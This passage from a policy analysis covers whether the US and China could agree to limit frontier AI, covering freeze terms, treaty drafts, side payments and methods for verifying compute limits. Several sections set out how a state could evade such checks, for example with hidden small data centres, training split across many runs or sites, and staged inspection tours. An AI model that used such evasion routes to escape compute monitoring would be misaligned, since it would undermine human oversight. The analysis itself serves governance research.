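How much the United States would give up by limiting AI depends on how far ahead it is, and estimates differ. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models, although American private investment had reached $285.9 billion. The gap also varies by task. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

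People in the industry also disagree about how far behind Chinese AI is. *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, quotes an Anthropic executive who put his company's lead over Chinese rivals at six to 12 months. It also quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who thought Chinese open models might be only two or three months behind.

A freeze would affect the two countries differently depending on its terms.

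| Terms | The state ahead | The state behind |
|---|---|---|
| Each stops where it is | Keeps its lead | Stays behind while the agreement lasts |
| Both may advance to the leader's current level | Loses its lead | Draws level |
| Both stop large training runs but keep existing models | Keeps its better models, but can't use its extra computing capacity to train new ones | Gives up less, because it has less capacity |
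| Both stay under a ceiling that rises over time | Gives up the chance to pull further ahead | Draws level and stays there |

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models the first kind of freeze, in which both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Each gains from a lower risk of catastrophe and from spending less on development, while the balance of power between them stays the same. The freeze looks fair compared with the present, but less fair to a government that expects to overtake its rival, because that government would give up a future lead.

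If American officials proposed such a freeze in the name of humanity, Chinese officials could suspect their motives, as Soviet leaders did with the Baruch Plan. The proposal would come after years of American efforts to keep China behind. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Washington first restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, then widened the controls to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nobody has formally proposed such a freeze, so there has been no negotiation to show whether this suspicion would prevent an agreement.

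The leader can be just as suspicious of warnings from rivals who are behind. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He had incorporated his own AI company that month, and critics later said he had wanted time to catch up. He had warned about AI for years and may have been sincere, but his rivals could not tell whether he was.

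A warning is more believable when the person giving it proposes terms that would hurt their own side. For the United States, this would mean offering China a chance to catch up. Plan A, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, includes such an offer. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that China might accept because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". An American president might refuse because a tie would end the US lead.

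### Countries that want cheap AI

Most countries have no frontier AI companies to protect, but they may hope to use other countries' models. Chinese open-weight models are far cheaper than the leading American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In its 2025 action plan, China also promised cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries to build AI skills, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Its motives are partly commercial, as Just Security points out that Washington and Beijing are both racing for a larger share of the world market.

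The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using both models, but developers could not train successors on the same scale. A government in Africa or South Asia might agree that AI threatens humanity and still object that richer countries had set the limit after getting what they needed. India and China made a similar complaint about limits on CFCs.

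### Is there a safer product to sell?

DuPont became more willing to accept limits on CFCs once it could expect to sell substitutes. AI companies might do the same if they had a safer product that was also profitable.

Some AI companies could gain from limits by selling reliable systems. Banks and hospitals want AI that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, so a company that learned to control its systems better than its rivals could sell that advantage, and would gain if the law made everyone else meet the same standard. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe systems built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars, so companies could sell those too. Plan A goes further and would let existing companies keep training and selling AI up to the level of the best human experts, inside monitored data centres. Alexander argues that AI at that level could produce enough growth to benefit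 everyone, including people who now oppose any slowdown.

However, AI differs from CFCs because customers did not need the property that made CFCs harmful. They wanted a refrigerator that stayed cold and did not care whether the chemical inside released chlorine into the upper atmosphere, so chemists could remove the harmful property and keep the useful one. With AI, the ability to plan and solve unfamiliar problems is a large part of what customers pay for, and that same ability would make a system hard to control. A tool without it is safer but can't do the same work.

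Reliability does not have this drawback, but it may not slow the race. Customers give a more reliable system harder tasks and more freedom, which increases demand for capable models. They also notice everyday errors more easily than a rare tendency to resist control, and they would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe. So they will pay for everyday reliability but may not pay enough for the kind of safety Hinton has in mind.

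The companies also differ in how well they could adapt. DuPont made many other products, as Google does, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI depend almost entirely on AI. The two have ordered computing capacity for general systems, and selling narrow tools would probably not earn enough to pay for it.

Supervised AI of the kind in Plan A is the closest thing to a CFC substitute. It would succeed only if its unsupervised competitors were banned, but CFC substitutes also needed rules against a cheaper product. The greater problem is that nobody yet knows how to control AI at the level described in Plan A, whereas DuPont's chemists had good reason to expect their substitutes to work. Scher and colleagues think research on controlling such AI has made little progress.

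### Side payments and their problems

If limits are not profitable in themselves, governments can offer a side payment, as they did through the Multilateral Fund for ozone.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to attract countries that are not leading in AI by offering them resources and technology. Plan A would offer them data centres on their own territory, use of the most capable systems and part of the wealth that AI creates. Such offers suit countries without frontier programmes, but China's restraint matters most at present, and Congress would be reluctant to send it money. A promise of future wealth is also hard to enforce, because a country would give up its own programme now and depend on the leading states to pay later, when they might be much more powerful.

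Scher and colleagues propose giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This is worth less if a country can already download a free model that is four months behind. The supplier could also withdraw access in a dispute. More access could also help a follower catch up. In Gan's example, a country six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. That figure comes from fitting Gan's model to a scenario, and nobody has measured it directly.

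The United States could offer to relax its chip restrictions, which China has long opposed, in exchange for limits on AI, but it has already relaxed some without getting such a limit. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Fudan University, Trump said in May that China had not approved purchases because "they want to develop their own". If he was right, Beijing no longer places much value on access to the H200, though it might value access to better chips.

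Better chips could also make an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it would run out of ideas to copy as it drew closer. With as much computing capacity as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The leader would then have less time to respond to cheating and would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. One answer is to supply chips only to data centres that both sides can inspect.

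Brookings advises against trading any concessions in the current US-China talks. It wants technical experts to share information regularly and build trust before the two countries negotiate limits. This would avoid an early fight over compensation, but it would also postpone the question of who would lose from limits.

None of these payments compensates the United States, which would give up the most. It would get China's restraint in return, but a president would value that only if they feared an unrestricted race more than losing the lead.

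### The case that only a few must agree

In Barrett's treaty model, cooperation is easiest to sustain when there are few key actors. On the narrowest count, AI has two, the United States and China. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes one race between two superpowers and another among "a handful of companies". Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, by Epoch AI's measure, and China is the nearest rival. Scher and colleagues expect that if these two countries agreed, they could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else.

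Companies do not need to sign a treaty, because their governments can bind them by law. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) accepts that American companies currently have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI, but it focuses on the US government, partly because rivals may see the companies' capabilities as an extension of American power. Companies can still lobby against a limit in their own country or help to write one. An agreement among companies alone would leave out state programmes, which could ignore any voluntary scheme, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concedes.

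Chip production is the strongest evidence that only a few states would need to agree. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Few can manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, but also Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A government that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would need thousands of chips from these suppliers.

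Alexander makes the problem sound too easy by saying that all these chip companies are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The most important factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, and any plan for Chinese inspectors to visit them would raise the most dangerous dispute between China and the United States. South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Controlling chips would therefore require about five or six governments to agree, which is still far fewer than the ozone treaty eventually needed.

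### The case that many must agree

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Once the model is published, anyone with suitable computers can run or modify it, and its developer can't recall it.

These models now come from several countries. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an earlier closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though it remained well behind the best models. The French company Mistral released a model with a trillion parameters in October 2026. An agreement between the United States and China would not bind Mistral unless France or the European Union joined.

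Models are also becoming much cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Far more people will therefore be able to afford to use everything a published model can do. The estimate covers the cost of running a model, not training one, so it doesn't mean that thousands of groups will soon build their own frontier systems.

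Training is also becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing operations needed to reach a given capability fall by two thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the limit in their treaty. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, but restricting it would bring universities into an agreement that otherwise concerned data centres.

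Developers can also get around restrictions on buying chips. Smugglers have moved restricted American chips into China, and a company that can't buy chips can rent computing time in another country. Rental is easier to control. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals that would require providers to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. But every country with large data centres would have to enforce the rule, or customers would move to one that did not.

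The spread of downloadable models is weaker evidence than it seems that many states would have to agree to limits, because many groups can follow the leading developers but fewer can advance the technology themselves. If followers depend on the leaders' ideas as heavily as Gan assumes, a pause by the leaders would slow everyone else too. Scher and colleagues think a US-China pause without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up, compared with about six months for an American pause alone.

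### The count depends on the limit

| What the agreement limits | Who could break the limit |
|---|---|
| The largest training runs | A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China |
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Any organisation with about a thousand advanced chips |
| Any use of a dangerous capability | Anyone who can run a model that has it |

A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed, would take about three weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations. They would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and almost any government could afford. A group of 16 chips, the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would take about four years to perform the same number of operations.

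A limit on the largest training runs is the easiest to negotiate, and it could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but it wouldn't help against one that someone has already released. If the fear is loss of control over a system far more capable than today's, agreement among a few governments may be enough for now. To keep criminals from using AI to design a virus, governments might have to stop millions of people, and they would have to rely on ordinary policing and on protecting likely targets.

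Delay increases the number of parties that must agree to a limit. Better methods and cheaper chips allow more organisations to break a given limit, and each new AI programme creates companies and officials with a reason to defend it. An existing agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. In Gan's main example, computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a cheat could reach the frontier faster, and after about 19 months the pause is no longer worth policing. The 19-month figure depends on invented payoffs and is not a forecast. The trend is more reliable because it follows from the growth of computing capacity.

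### What treaty proposals offer

| Proposal | Who must join | Reasons to join | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Any two states | A promise to work on sharing AI's benefits | Six months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Access to monitored AI, with chips denied to outsiders | 12 months' notice |
| Finke | NATO members and China | Reputation and pressure from other members | Five years, with a possible two-year extension, or four months' notice |
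| Plan A | The United States and China, with others joining later | Use of the best AI and a share of its wealth | Shared ceiling rises until the mid-2030s, followed by a pause until about 2040 |

Miotti's draft treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two small countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without reducing the danger. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by requiring ratification from parties that together consumed two thirds of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing capacity. Scholefield and colleagues say their proposed treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

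Scher and colleagues deal with the problem by putting the United States and China on an executive council that could later admit others. This reflects who has power over AI today and lets the council act quickly, but everyone else would have to accept rules that two rivals had made. A critic of Plan A makes a related objection in *AI 2040*, arguing that an agreement should narrow what states can bargain over, because states will hesitate to sign if later decisions depend on who has the most bargaining power.

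The incentives in these drafts also show that their supporters rely only partly on the shared threat. The preamble by Scher and colleagues refers to "the deaths of all people", and they expect other countries to sign once those countries understand the danger. But their text also provides for sanctions, bans on exporting chips to non-members and, in the last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would similarly restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet international standards. Trade penalties of this kind helped the ozone treaty, and they would work even on a government that did not believe the warnings.

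A government that is unsure about the danger will join a treaty more readily if it can leave quickly, but the other members need time to respond when it does. Finke bases the four months' notice on the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips. In a sample of 86 agreements, about 70 percent required longer notice. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

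Open withdrawal may be less dangerous than it sounds, because it gives rivals time to respond. Suppose a country gave four months' notice before leaving and then took 4.4 months to catch up, the figure in Gan's less favourable example. Its rivals would have more than eight months, about twice as long as if it had cheated and been caught on the first day. A government that wanted to overtake the others would therefore do better to stay in the treaty and cheat, if it could avoid being caught.

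## Whether limits on AI could be verified

Even imperfect verification can lead a government that fears AI to hold back. The government has to decide before it knows what its rival is doing, and in the two-state example it needed to be about 71 percent confident that its rival would hold back too. Suppose it starts out 50 percent confident, and then inspectors who would catch 60 percent of cheats report that they found nothing. An honest rival would always get a clean report, and a cheat would get one 40 percent of the time. The chance that the rival is honest therefore rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71 percent, which is just enough.

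### What inspectors would have to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, that known data centres were not also used for undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so excellent inspections of known sites achieve little if hidden ones are easy to build.

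A limit on the computation used in training is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors only have to measure an amount, but that amount is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Testing what a model can do would be more direct, but Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can alter the results, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

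Checking how people use a model is even harder, because anyone who copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run it elsewhere. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that even five years of serious effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies keep secret.

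### Keeping track of chips

Most proposals start with a registry of AI chips, their owners and their locations. New chips are easier to register because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 percent to specific data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. A government with a tenth of those could run a large secret AI programme.

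Servers in known places could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is near Singapore. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that this would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Few of the other methods have a published cost. The check would fail if someone extracted the secret key that signs a chip's replies and used it in another device.

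### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and the equipment that removes so much heat looks unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four below it. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

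Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady demand of 10 megawatts stands out, but a hundred chips use about as much power as an ordinary medium-sized business. Even a large, steady load might come from climate modelling or cryptocurrency mining, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. A government that deliberately concealed a site could hide more chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

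How much this matters depends on the limit. The proposals they compare cap training at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows roughly how long hidden H100 chips would take to reach each cap at half their maximum speed.

| Ceiling (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 weeks | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 8 months | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| 10²⁶ | 6 years | 8 months | 3 weeks |
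| 10²⁷ | 63 years | 6 years | 8 months |

Satellites would help a great deal in verifying a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations per training run, but a developer could break a ceiling of 10²⁴ within a month at a site too small for satellites to recognise. Unlike illegal production of CFC-11, a secret training run also leaves no chemical trace for other countries to sample.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lower ceiling and avoids this problem by requiring owners to move their chips to monitored sites. Any larger cluster elsewhere would violate the treaty, whatever its owner used it for. The Baruch Plan took the same approach to nuclear plants.

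### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips, install cameras and watch the gates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes remote tours in which an auditor directs staff through a data centre by video, though a dishonest operator could stage a video tour more easily than an in-person visit.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Chips training a large model together have to exchange a lot of data, while a chip answering users' questions sends out only a little text. Slow outside connections would therefore block large training runs but still let companies serve their customers.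 Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the limit would also hamper services that produce images or video, and it would stop working if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

### Checking a training run without seeing the model

A developer could prove more about its training by keeping records that inspectors can test. During training, its computers would save copies of the unfinished model and give inspectors a short code calculated from each one. The code reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if the developer later altered the copy. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training and have a computer rerun each one from a saved copy to check whether the result matched the next saved copy. They would also compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time, because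 a secret training run would leave some chip time unaccounted for.

Neither government would let the other check its training runs by repeating them on computers the other controls, because that would mean handing over saved copies of the model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, and that releases only the result of the check. Each side would have to believe that the other had not hidden a way to steal models from the data centre.

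The codes could come from security features in existing chips or from separate devices that record the data passing between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to record all traffic into and out of a cluster as evidence for later checks. Separate devices have a political advantage because the two governments could build them together from simpler parts. But Baker and colleagues still list as open problems how to detect code and data designed to fool the repeated training, and how to estimate precisely what a cluster could have done.

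### Devices inside chips

Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. A treaty would need a counter that the owner could not alter. Some designs also stop the chip after a permitted amount of computation unless a regulator renews its licence.

These chips would sit in the rival's buildings, where its best laboratories could take them apart. Ansari thinks such attacks would be too laborious to repeat on thousands of chips, and worries more about a government that plants a weakness in the design or at the factory. Each side would have reason to suspect such a weakness in the other's chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Ansari therefore recommends designing chips to show inspectors evidence of tampering, rather than trying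 to make tampering impossible.

An off switch would let whoever controlled the licences shut down another country's AI, and few governments would accept that. Some proposals would require several governments to approve each decision, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret AI programme needs staff, and some of them may report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the verification methods closest to ready, since they require no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are, and a government can threaten whistleblowers and their families. Interviews with engineers are similarly vulnerable if the engineers can lie convincingly.

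Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, but evidence from spies is hard to use. A government that publishes it may lose the source and with it the ability to detect the next violation.

### Why states refuse inspection

The inspection methods that would reveal the most about a training run would also give inspectors the most opportunity to learn secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why states refuse to limit their weapons, because they could allow inspections to detect it. But inspectors who confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement must allow enough access to catch cheating without making the inspected state vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access does both.

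Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. Suppose one state could secretly try to build a weapon. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more than being caught and punished. The rival notices a failed attempt with probability τ. The agreement makes the two states better off by S in total, which is the most the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. If discounting is small enough to ignore, the agreement can last only if

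[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ is 20 percent, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 30, the rival has to notice at least half of the failed attempts. If S is 60 instead, noticing one in eight is enough.

This supports the weaker version of the claim about AI. If both governments think a race would be disastrous, an agreement is worth more to them and can last with less monitoring, as long as the gain from cheating has not also risen. But fear of AI does not make inspection any safer. A complete registry of data centres would also be a list of targets for the kind of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes.

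Coe and Vaynman find a conflict between verifying limits and protecting military secrets in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it no longer had banned weapons, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. These governments also had other reasons to refuse limits, so the cases do not show that the need for secrecy alone prevented agreement.

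### Data centres with military and civilian users

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies to see when states can allow enough inspection to verify an agreement without exposing their defences. They asked how easily an observer could tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and the civilian economy used the technology. Where military use was hard to recognise and the technology was widely used, as with drones and cyber weapons, states almost never reached agreements. They call this combination a "dead zone". Military use of nuclear technology is also hard to recognise, but the technology has fewer uses, so inspectors can visit a plant without learning much about the rest of a country's defences.

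By these criteria, AI looks close to the dead zone. The same chips could be used for banking or for planning air strikes, and the building would look the same from outside. Inspectors who watched the chips closely enough to find a banned training run might also learn which targets an army was studying.

A limit on training can avoid part of the difficulty. If the same ceiling applies to armies and companies, inspectors have to establish only the size of a training run, not its purpose. But the armed forces would have to accept the ceiling, because exempting them would give states an obvious way to cheat. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other secret equipment, which would make inspections less risky. States have accepted some danger from disclosure before. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their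 nuclear bases were.

### What earlier inspectors could do

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements for controlling dangerous technology and at least one failure or dispute in each.

| Arrangement | Power to inspect | Failure or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Visits nuclear facilities and reports to the UN Security Council | Iran concealed nuclear work that an opposition group exposed in 2002 |
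| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons | Routine and short-notice visits, alongside satellites | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine visits and investigations of suspected violations | Syria used chemical weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | None | Members accused Russia of blocking updates to the list of controlled goods |

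Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong inspection powers. The Iranian case suggests that these powers should cover undeclared sites, since the agency's inspectors found the violations only after outsiders told them about the programme. The dispute over exports suggests that no single member should be able to veto technical changes, which an AI agreement would need often.

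The cases also show that good inspection does not save an agreement that a government no longer wants. Russia suspended its participation in the last START treaty over Western support for Ukraine. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying. Inspectors can tell governments about a violation, but they cannot make them respond, and the IAEA has no power to punish anyone.

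### Will large training runs stay visible?

A government that was breaking a treaty could spread frontier training over many small sites, even if this cost more. Optimists about verification point out that this training needs huge buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips from a few factories, but they are describing how companies train models when they have no reason to hide.

Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers in different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the training harder to recognise from its traffic. These models are far smaller than frontier systems, and researchers don't know whether the method can work for the largest ones, so for now it undermines low limits on the size of training runs more than high ones. A developer could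 also evade a limit by splitting up a training run. Ansari cites a calculation that a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could look like 58 separate runs of 10²².

Better algorithms are a more certain problem. Finke notes that a ceiling on computation does not stop progress, because developers can still improve their data and methods. They can also add abilities after the main training run. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, usually takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. A developer could also train a large model in secret and use its answers to teach a smaller, legal one, or run a legal model for longer on each question. Inspectors who measured only the size of training runs would miss all of this. Lower limits on later training, like the one in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, would cover some of it, but inspectors would have to watch many more organisations.

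Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others acquire the same abilities. This is a more modest aim than a permanent ban, and the evidence on detection supports it better.

### What could be ready, and when

The estimates below come from Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart and Ansari.

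| Method | Estimated time until usable |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and visits to declared data centres | Little or no new technology needed |
| Chip registry | Less than a year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | Less than two years |
| Chips that report their location | Two to four years |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, plus a year to make and install |
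| Tamper-resistant meters in new chips | 18 months to four years to develop, plus four years to become widespread |
| Training runs that start only with several governments' approval | No clear route |

These times count from the start of serious work. Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated secure meters and checkable training records as needing research and development. The delay matters because registries depend on chip-making being concentrated, and that may change as China spends heavily to make its own advanced chips.

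The reviews reach different conclusions about what states could verify today, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much access governments would allow. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on computation in data centres were not yet verifiable, but would be after about five years of serious effort. They looked for methods that would work even if governments insisted on protecting their most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart thought many agreements could work even if governments needed them very soon. They assumed that leaders would be alarmed enough to admit foreign inspectors, who can often make up for missing technology.

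Belief in a shared danger could therefore matter more when states negotiate verification than at many other points in a negotiation. Leaders who feared AI more than they feared foreign inspectors could begin basic checks within about a year, while the rest would have to wait for equipment that might not be ready until the early 2030s, even if engineers started work on it now.

Governments could test some of this equipment before they agree on any limits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for a later treaty. But Chinese officials may be slow to trust a device in a treaty if the United States first used it to enforce export controls.
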